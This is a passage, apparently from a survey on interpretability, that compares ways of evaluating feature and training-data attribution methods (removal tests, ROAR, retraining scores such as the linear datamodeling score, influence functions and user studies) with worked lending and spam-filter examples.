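Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income ($x_1 = 1$) or a recent default ($x_2 = 1$). The model is $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, where 1 means refusal. For an applicant with both problems, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

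If we remove one feature at a time and record the effect, the credits are $(0, 0)$. The Shapley value with a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, because whichever problem is added first causes the refusal and the other has no further effect. Removing a feature changes it by 1 here, so the predicted effect of removing both is the sum of their credits.

| Removals in the test | Infidelity of $(0, 0)$ | Infidelity of $(0.5, 0.5)$ | Best possible credits |
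|---|---|---|---|
| one feature at a time | 0 | 0.25 | $(0, 0)$ |
| both features together | 1 | 0 | any pair that adds up to 1 |
| all three removals, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 | $(0.33, 0.33)$ |

To predict the effect of every removal correctly, the credits would have to satisfy $\phi_1 = 0$, $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which is impossible. Every attribution therefore mispredicts at least one removal, and which error matters most depends on how often each removal is tested. The Shapley value predicts better than $(0,0)$ when more than a fifth of the trials remove both features. When all three removals are equally common, neither method gives the best attribution.

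Yeh and colleagues prove the general version. If the test removes single features, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is *occlusion*, the effect of removing each feature alone. If the test makes tiny changes, it is the gradient. Weighting all subsets in a particular way gives the Shapley value. In the lending example, that weighting gives infinite weight to removing both features, so the credits must add up to 1, and an equal split then makes the smallest errors on the single removals. A deletion curve couldn't distinguish $(0,0)$ from $(0.5, 0.5)$, because both rank the two features equally.

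The better answer depends on what the applicant wants to know. A credit of zero is correct for an applicant who asks whether a higher income alone would have secured the loan, but one who asks why the lender refused needs to hear about both problems. A notice that listed only factors whose removal on its own would reverse the decision would be empty, and the guidance that Shanklin and colleagues cite forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason.

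### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may drop sharply because the altered image is strange, even if the removed pixels contained nothing important. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms for this reason. This effect badly distorted the ranking of methods for the erratic hand-built network in the previous section.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't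 use it.

Their solution, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), includes this retraining in the test. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The experimenters replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with an average colour, train new networks on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better method. For comparison, they run the same procedure with random rankings and with a filter that finds edges without using the model.

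Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three photo collections. They made 540 altered datasets, some with the top pixels removed and others with those pixels kept instead, and trained five networks on each. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the attributions before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

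This was evidence against the idea that good axioms would produce good attributions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly under ROAR despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity, and cited this as a reason to use benchmarks. Its test used only small images because retraining on ImageNet required too much computation.

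### Retraining tests a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks whose accuracy they measure are not the network that the attributions describe. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

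The second possibility matters in the example where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. If an attribution correctly gives all the credit to $x_1$, ROAR removes $x_1$, the new model learns to use $x_2$, and accuracy stays perfect. An attribution that gives all the credit to $x_2$ gets the same score. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in several stages, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is removed. The drop shows that the features are redundant, but not which one the original model used.

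Even the artificial data Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has this ambiguity. Of 16 features, four contained a weak signal mixed with strong shared noise, and the other twelve contained only noise. They tested the ranking that put those twelve first, which they considered the worst possible. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good, but with retraining it held until the removals reached the four informative features. They took this as a success for ROAR.

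But the twelve features are suppressors, like the second microphone in the previous section. A least-squares model uses them to subtract the shared noise from the signal, so removing them made the original model worse. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the twelve features. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model didn't need them, because the four informative features were enough to cancel the noise. The first result is the relevant one for an engineer debugging the original model.

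### Later findings about ROAR

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. They compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

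This suggests an easy way to improve a score. Song and colleagues blurred attributions from several methods, without using the image or the model, and repeated the test on three datasets. Average accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better score. Replacing each pixel's credit with the largest credit nearby lowered accuracy in 74 of 81. Attributions that varied less from pixel to pixel tended to score better, even without blurring.

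They also give a proof using two independent coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. Each attribution highlights one of the tosses, depending on the model. If we edit every attribution to highlight the first toss, the attributions no longer carry any information about the model. Yet the ROAR score improves, because removing the first toss always removes the only information about the label.

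The blurring experiment alone would not prove that ROAR is biased. Averaging neighbouring credits can reduce noise in an attribution and bring it closer to the right values, even though it can't add information about the model. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is stronger evidence because neither ranking used a model.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a smaller case of the same effect. Its method scored slightly below GradCAM, whose maps are coarse, until the researchers smoothed its attributions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of the winning methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they removed. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of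 the attributions with the ROAR scores, rather than abandoning ROAR. Their experiments covered only images, where neighbouring features are unusually similar.

### More realistic replacements

Another response to strange inputs is to keep the original model and replace the removed pixels with less unusual ones. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues describe *RemOve And Debias* (ROAD), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. Its inventors worried that the outline of a removed region could reveal the class, as a bird-shaped grey patch would. Estimating the pixels makes the outline harder to see, and the model does not need retraining.

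ROAD doesn't remove the preference for smooth attributions. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Duan and colleagues add that the estimated pixels have content of their own, so nobody can guarantee that their effect on the output is neutral.

More realistic replacements can also make the test miss a feature the model uses. In the copied-feature example, the most realistic replacement for a missing $x_1$ is the identical value of $x_2$, so the output doesn't change when we remove $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. Only an unrealistic input, where the two features differ, can reveal that the model uses $x_1$.

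The treatment of removed pixels can considerably change how well a method scores. Duan and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 combinations of network, dataset and order of removal, without retraining. Integrated gradients, which had done worse than random rankings under ROAR, came second overall.

### Randomising the weights

Some tests avoid removal. If an attribution describes what a trained network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the attributions before and after. The plain gradient and GradCAM attributions changed. Those from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random, so its convincing pictures of objects provided little information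 about how those layers affected the network's decision.

The test is good at exposing methods that mostly trace edges in the image. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a method is accurate, since a method that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass. Binder and colleagues (2023) make this point about uninformative attributions in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, and they also question whether failing the test shows that a method is inaccurate. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image. Those parts probably still influence the output, so an accurate attribution should keep some of its original pattern. They conclude that how much an attribution changes is a poor basis for ranking methods.

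An attribution definition can also be insensitive to some changes in the weights by design. With the copied feature, even exact conditional Shapley values stay the same when the model switches from using $x_1$ to using $x_2$.

### Stability under small changes

Another family of tests requires similar inputs to have similar attributions. Yeh and colleagues define *max-sensitivity* as the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a distance $r$:

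$$\max_{\|y - x\| \leq r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|.$$

They point out that a method giving every input the same attribution gets a perfect stability score, so stability is useful only alongside some measure of accuracy.

The case for stability depends on the model treating nearby inputs alike. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that networks often don't, so a poor score on existing metrics may reflect a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method. When they added noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. An attribution that stayed the same across such copies would not reflect this change in the network's behaviour.

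To test this argument, Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three image datasets. The usual sensitivity metric ranked attribution methods differently on the two networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, integrated gradients came last for the accurate network but fourth for the inaccurate one. They propose comparing an image only with similar images that receive a similar score for the predicted class. They generate these images with a separate network for each original image. Their metric ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

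They wanted a consistent order, but consistency doesn't show that the order is right, because a metric that always put the methods in alphabetical order would be just as consistent. A model can also give similar outputs for different reasons. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, the inputs $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ are very close and give the same output, but the integrated-gradients credits switch from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$. The Shapley values hardly change, from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$. Both calculations are exact, so a stability test would favour the Shapley value because of its definition.

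Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, as measured by the correlation between the credit given to removed pixels and the change in output. Yeh and colleagues had reported that careful smoothing usually improved stability and lowered infidelity. The two groups measured faithfulness differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

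### Why not optimise the score itself?

Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah, who also worked on the random-label test with bird photographs, raised a more basic difficulty in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). If a removal score measures the quality of an explanation, we could search for the explanation with the best score. It is unclear why anyone would instead use a method designed for another purpose and hope it scores well.

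For infidelity, this search is a linear regression. We change the input at random many times, record how the output changes, and fit the credits that best predict those changes. In the lending example with three equally common removals, the result is $(0.33, 0.33)$, and no other method can beat it on that test. Other scores have optimisers too. Kiourti and colleagues mention GreedyAS, which was built to optimise a particular robustness score, and expect it to win any comparison that uses that score. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the DeepFaith system trains an explainer on ten metrics at once.

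A method can optimise a removal score even if its designers don't describe it that way. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure compares an applicant with an approved reference profile and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this is the same as choosing the notice that scores best on a certain removal test. A good result on that test would therefore be no evidence that the bank had chosen the right procedure.

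An attribution method could still be useful as a shortcut to a ranking of features with a good deletion curve. Ten features can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and a photograph has thousands of pixels, so an exact search for the best curve is infeasible. A gradient takes about as long as running the network a few times. If everyone accepts the score as the definition, a contest can rank such shortcuts fairly.

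But many people would not accept the attribution with the best deletion curve, because it might highlight only a few scattered pixels that happen to confuse the network when they turn black. Anyone who rejects it must want something from an attribution that the score doesn't measure, and needs to say what that is before using the score to rank other methods.

With few features, we can report the experiments instead of an attribution. We can tell the refused applicant that fixing either problem alone would have changed nothing and that fixing both would have secured the loan. This is more accurate than any pair of credits. With many features, there are too many possible sets to remove, so we need some summary. One credit per feature can't reproduce the results of all those removals, and the choice of removal test determines which results the credits should reproduce.

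## The view that attribution should be defined as a prediction about retraining

When a spam filter flags a genuine invoice, *training-data attribution* gives each training email a number for how much it contributed to that output. Some researchers define this contribution by how the model scores the invoice after being retrained without some of the emails.

Retraining provides a test that attributions to input features lack. The retrained model's output can be observed, like a loan default, and compared with the prediction. The experimenter also doesn't have to invent a replacement for the removed data, as they would for deleted pixels, because a training set without a few of its emails is still an ordinary training set. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore judges an attribution by how well it predicts what the model would output after training on only part of its data.

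### Leave-one-out retraining and datamodels

*Leave-one-out retraining* removes one training example, retrains the model and records the change in its output. Doing this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues removed many examples at once in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained networks on random subsets of the data and fitted a regression that predicts the output from the list of examples present. If $\mathbf{1}_S$ is a vector with a 1 for each example in subset $S$ and a 0 for every other example, the attributions are the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

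$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1,$$

where $f(S_j)$ is the output after training on $S_j$, and the last term pushes most coefficients to zero. To check the predictions on new subsets, they trained 100 networks on each subset and averaged the outputs. The two matched almost perfectly.

Datamodels optimise the evaluation score directly, which is the alternative Zhou and Shah raised. However, fitting them well can take tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. Other methods are attempts to get similar predictions with less computation.

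### A score for predictions about retraining

Park and colleagues score these predictions with the *linear datamodeling score*:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the attributions of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs, then average over test examples.

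A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in the right order, and a score of 0 means they are no help. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough.

Suppose a spam filter learns from five emails. Emails $a$ and $b$ are identical invoices that somebody mislabelled as spam. Training on either or both of them adds 60 points to a new invoice's spam score. The other three emails are labelled correctly. Email $c$ adds 10 points, $d$ adds 4 and $e$ subtracts 4. Without any of the five, the score is 20.

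Leave-one-out retraining gives the credits $(0, 0, 10, 4, -4)$. The Shapley value, with emails as the players, gives $(30, 30, 10, 4, -4)$. A referee now trains the filter on four pairs of emails:

| Emails kept | Output after retraining | Sum of leave-one-out credits | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, e$ | 76 | −4 | 26 |
| $b, d$ | 84 | 4 | 34 |
| $c, e$ | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| $c, d$ | 34 | 14 | 14 |

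From lowest to highest, the outputs have ranks 3, 4, 1 and 2. The Shapley sums have the same ranks, so they score 1. The leave-one-out sums have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, each of which is off by two. For $m$ subsets with rank differences $d_j$, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{4 \times 15} = -0.6.$$

Now suppose the referee removes only one email at a time:

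| Email removed | Output after retraining | Sum of leave-one-out credits | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| $c$ | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| $d$ | 86 | 6 | 66 |
| $e$ | 94 | 14 | 74 |

Leave-one-out now scores 1 and the Shapley value 0.4. The reversal doesn't depend on which subsets the referee drew. Over all ten pairs, leave-one-out scores 0.29 and the Shapley value 0.88. Over all five single removals, leave-one-out scores 1 and the Shapley value 0.16.

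No credits could score 1 in both tables. Getting the single removals right requires giving $a$ less credit than $c$, and $e$ less than $d$. But ranking the pair $a, e$ above the pair $c, d$ requires giving $a$ and $e$ the larger total. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, calls the Shapley value of each training example the exact solution in principle. In this example, the Shapley value is the better choice for predicting large removals but the worse one for small removals.

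The conflict arises because the score adds up individual credits, and a sum can't express that $b$ matters only when $a$ is absent. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this by predicting the output for each subset directly, including joint effects. It notes that two such predictors can differ but have the same individual credits, so a test of the credits alone can't distinguish them.

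The amount of training data removed varies widely across published work. *LoRIF* (2026) trains on random halves of the data, while other papers remove as little as 1%. Scores from these tests aren't comparable, even on the same dataset.

### What the best methods achieve

The best results so far come from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. They give each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. They then differentiate the output through the entire training run, which shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

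$$\Delta(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Scores fell as the removals grew to 20% of the data, because the formula assumes that effects add linearly. Unlike the earlier methods, MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The linear datamodeling score doesn't reflect this, since it uses only the order of the changes.

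For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 image took about 15 minutes on a single processor, and the earlier methods took 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for every test example, whereas the earlier methods need roughly the same total computation however many test examples there are.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce computation by sharing backward passes among test examples. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted combination of many test examples, so they used 50 or 100 passes to estimate the attributions for 500 CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the data removed, 50 passes gave a score of 0.34 and 100 gave 0.45. A separate pass for each image gave 0.91, or 0.78 with 5% removed. On a small language model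 fine-tuned on children's stories, separate passes scored above 0.99 with either 1% or 5% removed, so the size of the removals mattered much less for this model than for the CIFAR-10 model.

They also found that the best approximation to the full table of attributions was not the best predictor of retraining. With 50 passes, one of their methods had a relative error of 0.49 on the table and scored 0.24 on predicting retraining. The other had a larger error, 0.84, but a better score, 0.34. The error measure gives more weight to test images with large attributions, whereas the score counts all test images equally. So people who agree on the exact values to estimate still need to choose a metric.

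Defining attribution as a prediction about retraining also lets researchers find out where an approximation fails. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, treats a network as approximately linear and compresses its gradients by random projection. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones, while too much compression can hide the influential ones. The analysis assumes that there are more training examples than parameters, which is often untrue for large networks.

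### One model or the average model?

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. The standard score therefore uses the average output over many training runs as the target for predictions. In practice, experimenters average only a few runs per subset, and the remaining randomness lowers every method's score.

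Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance caused by training randomness divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. With $R$ runs per subset, the ordinary correlation falls from $\rho$ to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10. Even perfect predictions of the average would then correlate at only 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five. For the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, $\lambda$ is 0.19 and the correlations are 0.92 and 0.98. A low score on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to training randomness than to the attribution method. For any one test example, though, the randomness lowers every method's score by the same factor.

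Vary and colleagues estimate the variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also published the outputs of their retrained models, so other researchers can score new methods without repeating the training.

Better statistics can't determine whether the average is the right target. Ilyas and Engstrom think people often want to know how a training example affected one particular model. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so only the choice of examples can change the output. Someone investigating a deployed filter may prefer this definition, while someone choosing data for future filters may prefer the average.

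Part of MAGIC's lead over earlier methods may come from the choice of target. Ilyas and Engstrom scored all the methods on single models, although they describe the earlier ones as predicting the average over training runs. They point out that MAGIC could also predict this average if its predictions were averaged over several training runs, but this multiplies the computation required.

MAGIC works only if the output responds smoothly to small changes in the weights on the training examples, and many standard training procedures don't have this property. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. This changes the question slightly, because data used only in those steps gets no credit.

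### Influence functions and the question they answer

*Influence functions* are a much older shortcut to leave-one-out retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. They estimate how the trained parameters $\theta^*$ would shift if an example $z$ counted slightly less, and extrapolate to removing it:

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

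Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. The estimates closely match the results of retraining for regularised logistic regression, but often don't for neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded in 2020 that influence functions were fragile and often wrong there.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

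- *Starting point.* Retraining starts again from the initial weights, whereas influence functions describe changes near the trained weights.
- *Proximity.* Programs add a *damping* term to make $H$ invertible. This has the same effect as penalising the network for moving away from its trained weights.
- *Unfinished training.* Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. More training would then change the network even if no example were missing, and influence functions leave this change out.
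- *Linearisation.* The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- *Numerical error.* Programs can only approximate $H^{-1}$ for a large network.

Bae and colleagues consider only linearisation and numerical error to be mistakes. The other three sources of mismatch arise because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. In the neural networks they tested, these three accounted for most of the mismatch.

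They then defined a quantity that includes the three differences, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It adjusts the trained parameters $\theta^s$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{N}L_z(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the predictions on examples other than $z$ roughly as they were, since $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, as if the network were forgetting it. The last term keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and $\lambda$ is now the damping strength.

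Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each network, they removed 20 examples one at a time and compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with three reference values. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
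| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The first column therefore provides no evidence that influence functions predict retraining from the initial weights. The same estimates do agree well with the PBRF in four of the five networks. Basu and colleagues had judged influence functions by a definition of attribution that the method didn't estimate.

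This defence is limited because Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF from the method's own formula, so good agreement shows that the approximation works but not that anyone needs the quantity. The definition also now includes the damping strength $\lambda$, which programmers introduced to make a matrix invertible. Developers who plan to delete an email and retrain the filter from scratch still need the quantity in the first column. The PBRF may be more relevant if they plan to adjust the existing filter.

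Retraining isn't a perfect reference either. Bae and colleagues argue that when training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example. The effect of one example may also be small compared with the random variation between runs.

Both definitions are still in use. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to evaluate the influence of groups of examples. EK-FAC, one of the methods that did badly against MAGIC, comes from the 2023 paper and was designed to target the PBRF, but the comparison with MAGIC judged it by retraining.

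### Substitutes for retraining

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to check attributions takes too much compute, so researchers use tests that need less. A common one is *mislabelled-example detection*, in which they give some training examples wrong labels and check whether an attribution method ranks those examples near the top.

The five emails show how this test can mislead. Leave-one-out retraining gives the mislabelled invoices $a$ and $b$ zero credit and ranks the correctly labelled $c$ above them, so it would fail the test even though it correctly predicts the effect of removing any one email. A program that looks for similar emails with different labels could pass without estimating any influence on the filter. Park and colleagues accept such tasks as useful proxies but warn that the results may depend too much on the details of the task. Bae and colleagues add that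 indirect tests make it hard to improve an estimator, because they don't measure its error.

Another substitute is the *tail-patch score*. To compute it, researchers train the finished model for one more step on the training examples that a method ranks highest, then measure how much more probable the original output becomes. According to *LoRIF*, this score agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score for every method tested except one based on similarity. However, the tail-patch score measures the effect of adding examples at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving them out from the start.

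*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attributions by their usefulness for three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts to the documents that support them. The paper also cites the evaluation toolkit quanda for this approach. A public leaderboard ranks the results, and no method was best at everything.

A classifier that rates how educational a text is gave the best data selection results for a model with one billion parameters after 30,000 training steps. The model's average accuracy was 50.6% with the classifier, 50.3% with a gradient-based attribution method that took about ten times as much computation, and 49.8% with random selection. Since the classifier does not use the model, this result is evidence about how to select data but not about which examples influenced an output.

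Results on the toxicity task also depended heavily on its design. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On the largest model, comparing internal representations detected the unsafe examples with a score of 0.99 out of 1. When they added harmless examples in which an assistant refuses a toxic request, the score fell to 0.59. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Similarity in style had apparently helped the attribution methods in the easier version. However, a refusal may influence how the model responds to toxic requests, so the task counts ranking it highly as an error even though the attribution may be correct.

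Earlier fact-tracing benchmarks had a similar problem, because the supporting documents often shared words with the question and a simple word search could find them. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a false fact and shared words were less helpful. Attribution methods then generally beat word search. On the largest model, though, the best attribution method found 62.6% of the relevant documents, while comparing representations found 62.5%.

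Some researchers define attribution differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines training-data attribution as finding the training passages most similar in meaning to an output, and states that this doesn't estimate the effect of removing them. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) still consider removing training data, but measure how much more uncertain the model becomes. A training email that changes a spam filter's score without making the filter more certain would receive credit under a datamodel but not under their definition.

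### Can input features be treated the same way?

Zhang and colleagues point out that attribution methods for training data and for input features are closely related. Leaving out a training example corresponds to removing a feature, and datamodels correspond to LIME, which also fits a linear model. Experiments on features also take much less compute, because they only require running the model again without retraining it.

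A model needs a value for every feature, so something has to replace the value of a removed feature. In the copied-feature example, the average output after removing $x_1$ is 0 if the replacement is zero, 0.5 if it is a random value, and 1 if it is a value that matches $x_2$. A referee can observe all three results and score predictions of any of them, but has to decide beforehand which replacement counts as removing $x_1$.

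Leaving out a training example has a clear meaning, but a developer might make other changes to the data. Deleting one of the two mislabelled invoices leaves the spam score at 90. Correcting its label instead could lower the score, because the training data would then contain the same invoice with both labels. The linear datamodeling score tests only deletion, so it can't show which attributions would be most useful to someone who plans to correct labels.

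## The view that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them

Someone who plans to delete a mislabelled invoice from the training data needs a different attribution from someone who plans to correct its label. If the right definition of attribution depends on the purpose, researchers could test whether an explanation serves its purpose instead of arguing about definitions. They would give the explanation to the people who need it, set them a task and count how often they succeed.

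Anyone can observe the outcome of this kind of test. A developer who has studied explanations of a model either predicts its next output correctly or doesn't. Researchers can therefore compare methods that define attribution differently without declaring any of the definitions correct.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguished three ways to evaluate explanations:

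- *Application-grounded* evaluation gives experts the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) uses the example of doctors who make diagnoses with a system's help, and whose performance researchers compare with a reasonable baseline.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three: choosing between two options, predicting a model's output (*forward simulation*), and working out what would change the output (*counterfactual simulation*).
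- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. It computes a score from a formal definition of a good explanation.

The axioms, planted truths, removal tests and retraining scores in the previous sections all belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such scores but, according to *Explanation from Specification* (2020), considered them most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers had already validated. Researchers using a deletion score, for example, would first have to show its value through experiments with people.

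### Studying explanations, then predicting without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a forward-simulation test with 1,150 online participants. Each participant went through these steps three times:

1. Study five images together with the model's answer for each. Most participants also saw a heat map for each image, while a comparison group saw none.
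2. Predict the model's answers for seven new images, without heat maps.

Colin and colleagues withheld the heat maps during the test because a heat map can reveal the model's prediction without explaining it. Suppose a method highlighted the top half of the image whenever the model classified it as a wolf and the bottom half whenever the model classified it as a husky. Participants who saw these heat maps would soon predict every classification, but they would have learned nothing about how the model distinguishes the two animals.

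There were three sets of images. In the first, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow. It was wrong about half of the images participants saw, so recognising the animal didn't help them predict its answers. The second contained leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart by shape. The third contained two species of fox that a standard network often confused.

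The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer, averaged over the three tests:

| Heat maps studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| control, made without the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
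| occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| GradCAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves and huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak because the control group did slightly better on the leaves than the group without heat maps.

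They also found that a method's deletion score didn't predict how much it helped people. If anything, methods with better scores helped less. Perhaps people don't benefit from more faithful attributions, or deletion scores may be a poor measure of faithfulness, for the reasons given in the section on removal tests.

They explain the fox result by arguing that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. Knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help unless people also know which ear shape counts as a red fox. In their data, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. If they are right, a better definition of attribution wouldn't have helped with the foxes, because any attribution gives each pixel only a number.

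### Placebo explanations

People may do better with an explanation just because they pay more attention, or because the display contains some other clue. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, controlled for this with a placebo. They asked 796 online participants to choose the more accurate of two models that predict New York Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, so the first was more accurate.

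Participants saw a bar chart of feature importance for each model. The numbers came from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear regression (ridge and lasso), or from a random number generator. Some participants saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with eight more, most of them categories. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

| Source of the chart | 19 features | 27 features |
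|---|---|---|
| random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
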